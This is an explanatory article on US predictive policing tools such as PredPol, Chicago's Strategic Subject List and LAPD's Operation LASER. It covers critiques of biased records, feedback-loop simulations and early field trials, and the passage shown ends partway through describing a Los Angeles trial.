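# Predictive policing after 2017: critiques, audits and public accountability

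## How police crime forecasting worked by 2017

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts of crime to decide where police go or whom they watch. Police departments in the United States began using it around 2010, at first for burglary and car crime and later for shootings. Place-based forecasting identifies small areas, often about the size of a city block, where crime is likely in a coming period. Person-based forecasting scores individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. Most systems in use forecast places, according to *Predictive Policing Systems*, an inventory kept by the research and advocacy group Upturn. Person-based systems still attracted much of the publicity.

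Place-based tools rely on the fact that crime clusters in certain places, partly because of the surroundings. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' workshop record *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson dates the idea of forecasting hot spots by algorithm to around 2009. He describes three early designs. One used mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Another combined past crimes with the season, day of the week, holidays and sporting events to colour a city map by risk. A third looked for risky features close together, such as petrol stations open late at night, and proposed changes to the place as well as patrols.

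All of these tools learn from police records, which include both reported and discovered incidents. A reported incident is a crime that a member of the public reports to the police, and a discovered incident is one that police record because an officer was there to observe it. Burglaries and car thefts mostly reach the police as reports from victims, while drug possession rarely does. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) focuses on this distinction because discovered incidents can come only from places where police already are. When police patrol a place because of a forecast, the incidents they discover there may raise the next forecast for that place, which critics call a feedback loop.

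### PredPol: a rate for every box

PredPol was the best-known place-based product. It grew out of work by mathematicians and social scientists, several of them at the University of California, Los Angeles, with the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which first used it in its Foothill area in 2011. The company became Geolitica in 2021 and was closing in 2023, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

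The method rests on a pattern that criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. After a burglary, the risk of another one nearby goes up for a while, either because the same people come back or because whatever made the first house easy to rob makes its neighbours easy too. Seismologists have a model for events that set off more events close by. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published in 2015, applied it to crime. They cut the map into square boxes 150 metres (about 500 feet) on a side and gave each box a rate:

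λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The background rate μ is the box's lasting level of risk, which the model estimates from the crimes recorded there over the previous 365 days. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i and t − tᵢ is its age in days. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. θ and ω are the same for every box.

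In an invented example, μ = 0.1 crimes a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, so θω = 0.03. A burglary yesterday adds 0.03 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, and a burglary two weeks ago adds 0.03 × exp(−1.4), or about 0.007. Together they raise the box's rate to roughly 0.13 crimes a day, a third above its background. The box now outranks one with a background of 0.12 and no recent crime, but if nothing else happens in either box, the order reverses within six days.

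Police records don't show which burglaries are aftershocks, so the program has to estimate μ, θ and ω from the dates and places of crimes. It uses a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation. Starting from a guess at the parameters, it calculates the probability that each recorded crime came from the background or was triggered by a particular earlier crime. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. If a crime happened today in the invented box, the probability would be about 74% that it came from the background, 20% that yesterday's burglary triggered it and 6% that the older one did.

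In the Los Angeles trials, the police computer sent the date, time, type and address of each new crime report to outside servers every hour. At four in the morning the program recalculated the rates and ranked the boxes, and the top twenty in each police division went onto a map for the shift. Officers received the map on paper at roll call and were asked to "get in the box" when they had time between calls. They decided for themselves what to do there. Twenty boxes covered between 0.4% and 1.3% of the land in the three divisions. Mohler and colleagues made some of the design choices for convenience. They matched the box size to a city block in Foothill because many tiny hot spots are harder to patrol than a few larger ones, and they describe the choice of 365 days as subjective.

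*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, describes the version in regular use, which differed in some ways. An inspector general is an official who has legal access to an agency's records, reviews its conduct and reports publicly. The software drew on ten years of crime data, and the department used it only for car theft and theft from cars. The department also tracked "dosage", the time police spent in the forecast areas, partly through locator devices in patrol cars.

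The formula does not use race, income or names, and its only measure of crime is the records. As Ensign and colleagues note, PredPol forecasts where incidents will be reported or discovered rather than where crime will happen. How much this matters depends on which records are used. A tool that uses only victims' reports of stolen cars is less open to distortion than one that uses drug arrests. According to Ferguson's workshop account, the earthquake-inspired tool did not use arrest data, but Ensign and colleagues treat PredPol's input as a mixture of reported and discovered incidents.

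### Chicago's scores

Chicago's police began scoring people in 2012 with the Strategic Subject List, also known as the heat list. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the list, which was inspired by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos's finding that gun violence was concentrated within small social networks. An early version had about 400 names. According to Upturn, which cited a 2014 police conference, the inputs included how often a person had been arrested alongside someone already involved in a shooting.

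That input was later dropped, and the list grew much longer. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) states that everyone arrested at least once in the previous four years received a score, whether or not they had a history of violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. A person who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the department gave identification numbers to arrestees but not to victims.

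The department removed the names from its records and sent the data to the university team, which calculated the scores and sent them back for the department to match to people again. Each score estimated the chance that a person would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The scale ran from 0 to 500. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the public release of the data, names eight inputs for the version of 2016:

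- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times the victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

The model's inputs did not include race or sex. They included both incidents reported to the police and incidents officers discovered themselves. People usually call the police about a shooting, but narcotics arrests depend heavily on where officers look. The next version of the model dropped narcotics arrests and gang affiliation.

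Chicago did not publish the weights. *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (The New York Times, 2017) estimated them by fitting a regression to the released scores, and found that a score fell by about 40 points for every ten years of age. By that estimate, a 20-year-old would score about 80 points higher than a 40-year-old with the same record.

Police officers, social workers and community leaders visited people with high scores at home, warned them that the police were watching, and offered help such as drug treatment or job training. A high score could also count towards selection for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports. A police spokesman quoted in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) said that people came to the department's attention at scores of 250 and above.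 The score combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot, so officers could not tell from it whether a person needed protection or investigation.

### Operation LASER's points

Los Angeles ran a much simpler person-based programme called Operation LASER. It began in the Newton area in September 2011 and had reached 12 of the LAPD's 21 areas by the end of 2017. The name came from a comparison with laser surgery, because police were meant to remove violent repeat offenders from a neighbourhood without harming the rest of it. One part of the programme ranked "chronic offenders" and the other marked zones for patrol.

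To find chronic offenders, analysts in each area read arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards (the notes officers make after stopping and questioning someone). They looked for violence or guns, picked people for a "work-up" and added up each person's points. The weights were fixed round numbers, so this was a checklist, not a fitted statistical model. The table shows how an invented man would score under the original rules.

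| Original rule | The invented man | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for gang membership | Police files list him as a member | 5 |
| 5 points for being on parole or probation | On probation | 5 |
| 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun | One arrest, three years ago | 5 |
| 5 points for any violent crime on the criminal record | None | 0 |
| 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the last two years | Four | 4 |
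| **Total** | | **19** |

The last rule did not cap the points a person could receive. A neighbour with none of the first four markers but twenty quality contacts would score 20 and rank above him. The written rules did not define a quality contact. LAPD staff told the Office of the Inspector General that it meant a field interview card describing an incident with a gun, a record that exists only because an officer stopped somebody.

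In 2017 the department changed the handgun and violence rules to give 5 points for each gun incident and each violent-crime arrest in the last two years. The hypothetical man's old handgun arrest would no longer count, leaving him with 14 points. If an analyst counted the incidents behind his four interview cards as gun incidents, he would have 34.

The twelve highest scorers in each area went onto its list if the commanding officer approved. An analyst could then produce a bulletin on each person with a photograph, address, vehicles, arrest history and recent police contacts, for officers to see at roll call or on their car computers. Recommended follow-up included sending a letter, knocking on the person's door, and checking warrants and parole conditions.

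To set LASER zones, analysts mapped gun-related crime and drew a box around the densest clusters. The box stayed in place for at least nine months, whereas PredPol's boxes could move from one shift to the next. LASER zones were closer to the hot-spot maps that police had used for years, with added software to count the dosage.

### Buyers, hopes and grants

At least 20 of the 50 largest American police forces had used some predictive policing system by 2016, and at least 11 more were exploring one, according to Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*. Ferguson's *Policing Predictive Policing* (2017) reports that PredPol alone had almost 60 departments as customers in early 2015, the largest of which were Los Angeles and Atlanta. Bigger companies followed, with IBM and Microsoft adapting data-analysis products they already sold and Motorola buying a smaller firm in the field.

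Police chiefs mainly hoped to deter more crime with the officers they had. Mohler and colleagues estimated that, with heavy call volumes and shrinking budgets, many departments could spare only an hour or two of patrol a day for a hot spot. If so, choosing better spots was the cheapest way to improve results. Vendors and police also presented the forecasts as objective, and even as an answer to complaints about race. PredPol said that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in rival methods. The Markup (2021) contrasted this claim with critics' reply that past crime data would carry old patterns of policing forward without any mention of race.

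The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe offered a more modest defence at the National Academies workshop. He argued that police have always forecast crime, even if only by having a sergeant send extra officers to streets he thinks are bad, and that an algorithm should be judged against the sergeant rather than against an ideal. This is a fair standard, but applying it requires measuring how well both perform.

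Federal money paid for several of the programmes. Chicago received $3.8 million in grants to develop its risk models. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance gave Los Angeles $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014 for LASER. About $413,000 of that money went to Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that helped design LASER and published evaluations of it. The LAPD was getting PredPol for free by 2019.

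### The objections

On 31 August 2016 seventeen organisations, among them the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a joint statement, the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016). Upturn's *Predictive policing is happening now* records that the group helped to draft it. The signatories made six complaints:

1. Secrecy about the tools prevented an informed public debate.
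2. The tools ignored community needs such as trust and less use of force.
3. They threatened constitutional rights.
4. Police used them to intensify enforcement when they could have directed social services.
5. Departments had mostly failed to try the same methods on officers at risk of misconduct.
6. Nobody was monitoring the racial impact.

Several of these rested on an argument about data. The signatories wrote that police statistics mainly document how police respond to the reports they receive and the situations they meet, and are not a consistent record of all crime. They argued that a forecast built on these statistics would send more enforcement to communities that already had too much, while appearing neutral. The argument is strongest for incidents that police discover themselves. Reported incidents also have gaps, since some people and neighbourhoods call the police less than others.

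Secrecy made it hard to tell how large the problem was in any given product. Upturn found that almost no vendor specified which crime records its system used or whether they included arrests. One vendor advertised that it could predict more than twice as much crime in every city it had examined, but did not disclose what it was comparing against. According to the ACLU statement, some vendors asked departments to accept gag clauses, or to promise officers' time to fight public records requests, as a condition of a trial of their software.

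There was also little evidence that police forecasting brought benefits. The published trials of PredPol's method had authors from the team that developed it. There was even less evidence for person-based forecasting. An evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that an early version of Chicago's list did not appear to have reduced gun violence, though the police contested this. Ferguson argued that researchers had studied near-repeat burglary with some rigour, but that departments then extended the approach to violent crime, and from places to people, without equivalent research.

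He also thought that the technology had developed much faster than legal and political accountability. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts about the individual, before stopping someone. The 2016 signatories insisted that a computer's output could never add to those facts. In practice, an officer who has just seen a face on a bulletin may find it hard to disregard. To address this, the LAPD's template for LASER bulletins included a printed notice, which the City Attorney's Office had approved in 2011. It advised officers that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone gave no grounds to detain or arrest anyone.

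## How biased records and patrols distort forecasts

Police records can be wrong before any forecast uses them, because officers recorded some incidents falsely or victims in some districts did not report crimes. Once police patrol according to the forecasts, those patrols also affect which incidents are recorded. Researchers have studied the first problem mostly through official findings and surveys, and the second mostly through simulation.

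### Records from unlawful policing

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified thirteen American police forces that had built or used forecasting tools in the same years that investigators or courts found them to be policing unlawfully. These included the forces of New York, Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona. The researchers used Justice Department investigations, court-monitored settlements and similar official findings to date the misconduct, then compared those dates with public information about each tool. In nine places, records from the period of misconduct were available for the tool to use. The public evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

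"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" applies the term "dirty data" to police records such as arrests on planted evidence, manipulated statistics and records that reflect officers' prejudices. These faults can make a forecast too high or too low. Planted drugs make a street look more criminal than it is. In New York, though, more than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures, and some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol, though there is no evidence that the wrong records went into the software.

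Chicago is the clearest case, because the inputs to its Strategic Subject List are public. In March 2015 the ACLU of Illinois examined the police department's own records of street stops, most of them from 2012 and 2013, and concluded that many of the stops were unlawful and that officers disproportionately stopped Black residents. The city agreed to independent oversight that August, but the former judge in charge continued to find unlawful stops. After the release of a video of an officer killing Laquan McDonald, a Black 17-year-old, federal investigators reviewed the department's records from 2011 to 2016. They found a pattern of unconstitutional force that most affected Black and Latino residents, and false or inaccurate police reports, some of which led to false arrests and convictions.

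The department was scoring people throughout this period. Its model counted arrests whether or not a court later convicted the person, so an arrest on a false report counted the same as any other. In the city, 56% of Black men under 30 had a score. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that the list reproduced the department's unlawful practices, but the figure can't separate the effect of bad arrests from real differences in who gets shot. That would require recalculating the scores without the doubtful arrests, which Richardson and colleagues did not have the means to do.

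The evidence is weaker elsewhere. New Orleans used software from the data-analysis company Palantir that drew on calls for service, police reports and field interview cards. The Justice Department had already found racial disparities in the city's youth arrests too large to explain by offending alone, and nothing in the public documents suggests that anyone corrected the records before the software used them. In Maricopa County, a federal court found that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped Latino drivers. Mesa, a city in the county, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016 and shared a regional data platform with the sheriff, but no document shows that the sheriff's records reached PredPol. For most of the nine places, Richardson and colleagues could establish only that biased records might have entered the forecasting tools, because details of the tools were secret.

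### Crimes that victims do not report

Even an honest police department has incomplete crime records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime enters the records only if someone reports it and the police then decide to record it, and that researchers can rarely get the data to tell the two steps apart. According to the American victim survey for 2018, victims or others reported 63% of robberies to the police, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

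Unreported crime can change which neighbourhoods rank highest only when the fraction reported varies from place to place. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how much this matters using Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across all 19 urban districts. Few cities have figures this detailed, and results from the American survey are published only for urban, suburban and rural areas. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18% across Bogotá's districts, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

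Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crime with an earthquake-type model like PredPol's, adjusted to match each district's victimisation rate. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its real reporting rate. They fitted the same kind of model to the full set of crimes and to the remaining "reported" crimes. Each simulated day, the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts became the hot spots, covering 5.7% of the city. Because the forecasting model matched the process that had generated the crimes, nearly all the error in the forecasts based on reported crimes came from missing reports.

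With complete data, the forecasts put about the right number of hot spots in every district. With reported crime only, Usaquén, where victims reported least, got 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, a large district with a high reporting rate, got 126.1%. The table shows how much true crime a cell needed, on average, before the second model picked it. With complete data, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. Akpinar and colleagues scaled the population down to save computing time, so only the ratios between the figures apply to a real city.

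| District | Residents victimised in six months | Victims who reported | True crimes per day needed to become a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to receive a patrol. A much simpler forecast, a moving average of past crimes in each cell, produced the same kind of error, so the problem comes more from the data than from the earthquake formula.

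The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts that received too many patrols were middle-class and working-class. American evidence on who reports crime is also mixed. One study found that victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. But in Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after the media publicised police violence against an unarmed Black man. Under-reporting can therefore leave a poor or minority neighbourhood with too few patrols as easily as too many, and the direction of the error may change after a single incident.

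Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for uneven reporting by dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but often picked the wrong cells. To see why, suppose two cells lie in a district where 13% of victims report, and that one had 20 crimes last month and the other 30. On average, the police would receive 2.6 reports from the first and 3.9 from the second. With numbers this small, the first cell would have at least as many reports as the second about 37% of the time by chance, and dividing both counts by 0.13 wouldn't change their order. A proper correction would need a separate survey for each of several hundred cells. These surveys would also have to record where each crime happened, since surveys usually record only where victims live.

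*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a way to flag areas whose records look unusual compared with those of similar areas. Auditors can use the method to decide where to look, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Drug records in Oakland

Akpinar and colleagues left out any effect of patrols on the records. The statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac had simulated that effect in 2016 for drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum summarised the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms, appears to reproduce the full article, in which Lum and Isaac argue that police records measure a mixture of criminality, policing strategy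 and relations between police and residents.

To see how far police records departed from actual drug crime, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland without police data. They built an artificial population of the city and used a national health survey to assign each member a probability of using drugs. They then ran PredPol's published formula on the police department's drug records. Next, they assumed that officers would find more drug crime wherever the forecast directed them, and added these simulated incidents to the data. The forecasts kept highlighting the same largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods, and moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

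Ensign and colleagues later used the same data, and their figures show how unequal the records were to begin with. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, while one they picked at random had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. The records therefore differed by a factor of 87, and estimated use by a factor of about 1.6. Dealing may explain some of that gap, because police records include it and it may cluster in different places from use, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

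### A model of the feedback loop

Lum and Isaac showed the feedback loop in one city with one program. Ensign and colleagues studied why the loop happens and whether it is inevitable, using a standard model from probability theory in which someone draws coloured balls from an urn.

In a simple urn model, one police officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, labelled with its district. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the district on the label and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball with that label is added. The officer's chance of discovering a crime equals the district's true crime rate. This assumption is generous because it gives the officer no bias.

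Even if the two districts have identical crime rates, the long-run share of patrols going to A is random rather than fixed at half. It follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of A and B balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. Any imbalance in the starting records and first few discoveries persists, because the officer gathers no evidence about the district that isn't drawn.

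Now let the crime rates differ and call them λA and λB. If A holds a share x of the balls, the chance of adding an A ball on a given day is xλA, and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − x)λB. Among the new balls, A's share is therefore:

xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB)

If crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each, A's share of the new balls is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.055), or 47.6%. This matches A's true share of crime, but each new ball also changes where the officer goes next. As long as the urn holds both kinds of ball, A's share of new balls is smaller than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps falling toward 0. In the long run every patrol goes to B, which has only slightly more crime.

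The runaway result can take a very long time to appear. The number of A balls grows roughly as the number of B balls raised to the power λA/λB. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls for each district would need about 350 billion recorded crimes before B held 90% of the balls if the rates were 10% and 11%, but fewer than 200 if they were 5% and 20%. Real programs also discard old records, which speeds up the process. The runaway result is therefore a practical concern mainly where districts differ a lot or the program uses only recent records.

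Most departments also receive reports from the public, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents separate weights. Suppose the weights are equal and reports also match the true crime rates. In a typical day A then gains balls in proportion to λA(1 + x), and B in proportion to λB(2 − x). The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its existing share:

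x = λA(1 + x) / (λA(1 + x) + λB(2 − x))

For crime rates of 5% and 20%, the solution is about 0.13, so District A has 20% of the crime but gets 13% of the patrols, roughly a third less than its share. Reports keep A's patrols from falling to zero, but B still gets more than its share because police watch it more. With closer rates of 10% and 11%, A ends with 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%, an error of 1.2 percentage points. Ensign and colleagues point out that the distortion is smallest when districts have similar crime rates, and that this is also when a forecast is least useful.

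### Dropping some of what patrols find

If 90% of patrols go to A, about 90% of discovered incidents will come from A even when crime is equal in both districts. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols, which here means discarding 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B. In the urn model, if x is A's share of patrols and λA and λB are the true crime rates, the chance of adding an A ball becomes xλA(1 − x) and the chance of adding a B ball becomes (1 − x)λBx. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates. A department could get the same effect by keeping every incident and giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

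Reports from the public do not need this filter. When both reported and discovered incidents count, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered ones. They give full weight to reports from the district without a patrol, because police discover no incidents there.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, comparing the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the busier one should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, that area's share went to 100%. Adding reported incidents with equal weight lowered the share, though by the equation above it would still settle near 60%. With the repair, it moved towards 56.7% in both cases. Because the repair filters the incoming data, it can also be used with a program whose workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol's published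 formula in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right share, while the filtered forecasts fluctuated around 56.7%, still with a lot of noise.

The repair depends on assumptions that a real department would struggle to meet. It assumes that officers discover crime, and the public reports it, at its true rate. Reporting in Bogotá clearly contradicts the second assumption, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail if these assumptions don't hold. The department must also know which incidents came from patrols and how often it patrolled each place.

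In the urn model, the officer visits each district in proportion to its forecast, whereas PredPol's maps showed only the highest-ranked boxes. Officers can't discover crime in a box they never visit, and reweighting can't recover incidents that nobody recorded. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 test of a similar rule by Adriane Chapman and colleagues. They scattered artificial crime evenly over a map, ran PredPol's method and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none formed when they removed the feedback.

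Patrolling outside the forecast areas would help with this. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated policing under 105 combinations of settings, using artificial crimes generated by a method similar to that of the Bogotá work. On average, its measure of unequal patrol allocation between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over a run. How often police discovered incidents outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much inequality grew, more than any other setting tested. Police discovered fewer incidents overall under the fairest settings, so a department that judges patrols by what they find would see the change as a loss.

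### The developers' reply

Companies that sold forecasting software objected that critics had modelled the wrong product. PredPol said it used no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Azavea, which made the rival product HunchLab, said its models covered property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports. Akpinar and colleagues take the objection seriously, and it is valid within limits. In the urn model, a program that learns only from victims' reports gives almost no weight to incidents that police discover themselves, so the feedback loop nearly disappears.

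It does not cover every tool. A forecasting model that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested in 2012 included juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole, and Chicago's scores used narcotics arrests. It also does not solve the other problem. The Bogotá simulation used only victims' reports, with no arrests or patrols, and its forecasts still went wrong. Richardson and colleagues add that officers still decide whether to treat an event as a crime and how to classify it.

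Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, altered real crime data to test how much this kind of bias affects a forecast, as Semsar and colleagues describe. He removed between 2% and 20% of crimes to imitate officers who play incidents down, and added the same percentages to imitate officers who exaggerate. He called a change noticeable if it moved the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation. Adding 10% was enough to have a noticeable effect, but removing crimes had one only when the bias was substantial. These results give some reassurance about small errors, but the parameters describe the whole fitted model. A recording bias that affects one neighbourhood may move that neighbourhood far up or down the ranking without changing the city-wide parameters much.

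Developers' second objection was that critics assume more patrols mean more recorded crime, whereas patrols are meant to prevent crime. Researchers linked to PredPol also reported that arrests in its Los Angeles forecast areas were no higher than the local crime rate would explain. If patrols do deter crime, recorded crime falls where officers go, which reverses the feedback. Akpinar and colleagues warn that the program may then move patrols away from a place because they are working there.

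### A comparison in Baltimore

Most of these studies compare a forecasting program with perfect knowledge of crime, which no police department has. The practical alternative is often an ordinary hot-spot map. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot maps in Baltimore, whose police began adopting forecasting tools around 2018. Their version of PredPol followed the published formula, and their hot-spot maps used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on the map at each past crime and adds up the heights. One map used the previous month of crimes, and the other used a longer history, starting with a year, to match the data PredPol received.

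The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day the program assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and the crimes came from the real records for that date. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so with k officers the chance that at least one detected it was 1 − 0.5^k. The program added the detected crimes to the data for the next forecast. Semsar and colleagues ran each of eight scenarios twenty times. The scenarios combined 40 or 400 officers, no public reports or a 40% reporting rate, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

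In seven of the eight scenarios, police using PredPol detected a larger share of crimes, on average, than those using the simpler maps it was meant to replace. PredPol also produced the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of police in five scenarios, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. It spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six scenarios.

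Under PredPol, however, inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one, and it usually grew faster. PredPol was more accurate on average over the whole run, but by the last day the longer map was the most accurate in six scenarios. A department that tested PredPol for a few months could reasonably prefer it and then regret the choice after two years, though nobody has run the simulation long enough to know.

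Whether patrols drifted towards White or Black neighbourhoods depended on the crime data used. With records of all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. With aggravated assaults only, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhoods most often over-policed were all Black except Downtown. The all-crimes result suggests that feedback does not always work against Black residents, although Black neighbourhoods in the simulation still received more police on average in most runs. By contrast, Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) reported that real PredPol forecasts elsewhere fell disproportionately on poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

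A shrinking racial gap did not always mean that policing was becoming more equal. In every scenario where the gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start, so the gap shrank on the way to an imbalance in the opposite direction.

Semsar and colleagues also compared fairness with accuracy. Scenarios with more equal treatment of individual neighbourhoods tended to be more accurate, while the racial gap had no clear relation to accuracy. This seems to conflict with an earlier result from George Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), they built fairness into the fitting of the earthquake model. Ordinary fitting chooses the parameters θ that make the recorded crimes most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood log L(θ). With a fairness penalty, the program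 maximises something of this form instead:

log L(θ) − χ·D(θ)

D measures how far patrols depart from demographic parity, which here means that each group receives patrols in proportion to its share of the population. χ sets how much weight the model gives to that departure. When χ is zero, the model is the ordinary one. As χ rises, the model fits the crime records less closely but distributes patrols more evenly. Mohler and colleagues found that they could make patrols proportional to population, but that the forecasts became less accurate.

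The two findings are compatible because Mohler and colleagues constrained a single model, while Semsar and colleagues compared different models and conditions, some of which were better on both counts. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy against recorded crime, so if the records exaggerate crime in one group's neighbourhoods, a forecast that corrects for this will score worse even though it is more accurate. If the records are sound, the penalty moves patrols from places with more crime to places with less, which harms victims. A city cannot tell from the penalty alone which of these it is doing.

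### What simulations leave out

The results of every simulation here depend heavily on the rule it assumes for how crime, patrols and records affect one another. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as the complete list of crimes, so any bias already in it counted as truth. They also applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so their simulation excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found. Neither their simulation nor the urn model lets patrols prevent crime. Semsar and colleagues tested their own version of PredPol's formula, so their results are not direct evidence about any product that Baltimore's police used.

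The models' largest gap is in how they represent officers' behaviour. In the urn model, the drawn ball determines where the officer goes, and in the Baltimore model, every assigned officer has the same chance of detecting a crime. Officers in Los Angeles had far more discretion. There would be little feedback if they mostly ignored the map, but they might record far more crime than the models assume if they treated everyone in a box as a suspect. Semsar and colleagues note that the second case is plausible, because a forecast of high risk may itself make officers more watchful.

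Simulation can help a department decide what to measure, but it cannot show how much biased records and patrols have distorted forecasts in a particular city. In one simulation study, the researchers did not check their policing results against a real deployment, and they knew of no data that would let them. Their results agreed with those of an urn model, but this is weak support because both models assume that police find more crime where they are sent. A real test would require running a police force under many different settings and recording what happened to the people it policed, which the researchers considered extremely difficult and ethically questionable.

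## Field trials of effects on crime and arrests

In a field trial, officers actually carry out the patrols, so researchers can test forecast-led patrol without assuming how patrols affect crime. They must still choose what to compare it with.

When a field trial compares predictive policing with ordinary patrol, any fall in crime may come from concentrating police where crime is common, which works without forecasting software. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of hot-spot policing in which noteworthy falls in crime and disorder were reported for 80% of the interventions. To find out what the software adds, researchers have to compare its maps with maps that analysts draw, while officers spend the same time and use the same tactics under both. A department that already employs an analyst needs this comparison when deciding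 whether to buy software, though one with no hot-spot patrols may care most about the comparison with ordinary patrol.

### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's method against analysts in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day an analyst and the program each chose twenty boxes on a map, working separately, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. The team dropped days when the analyst was away, which left 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's.

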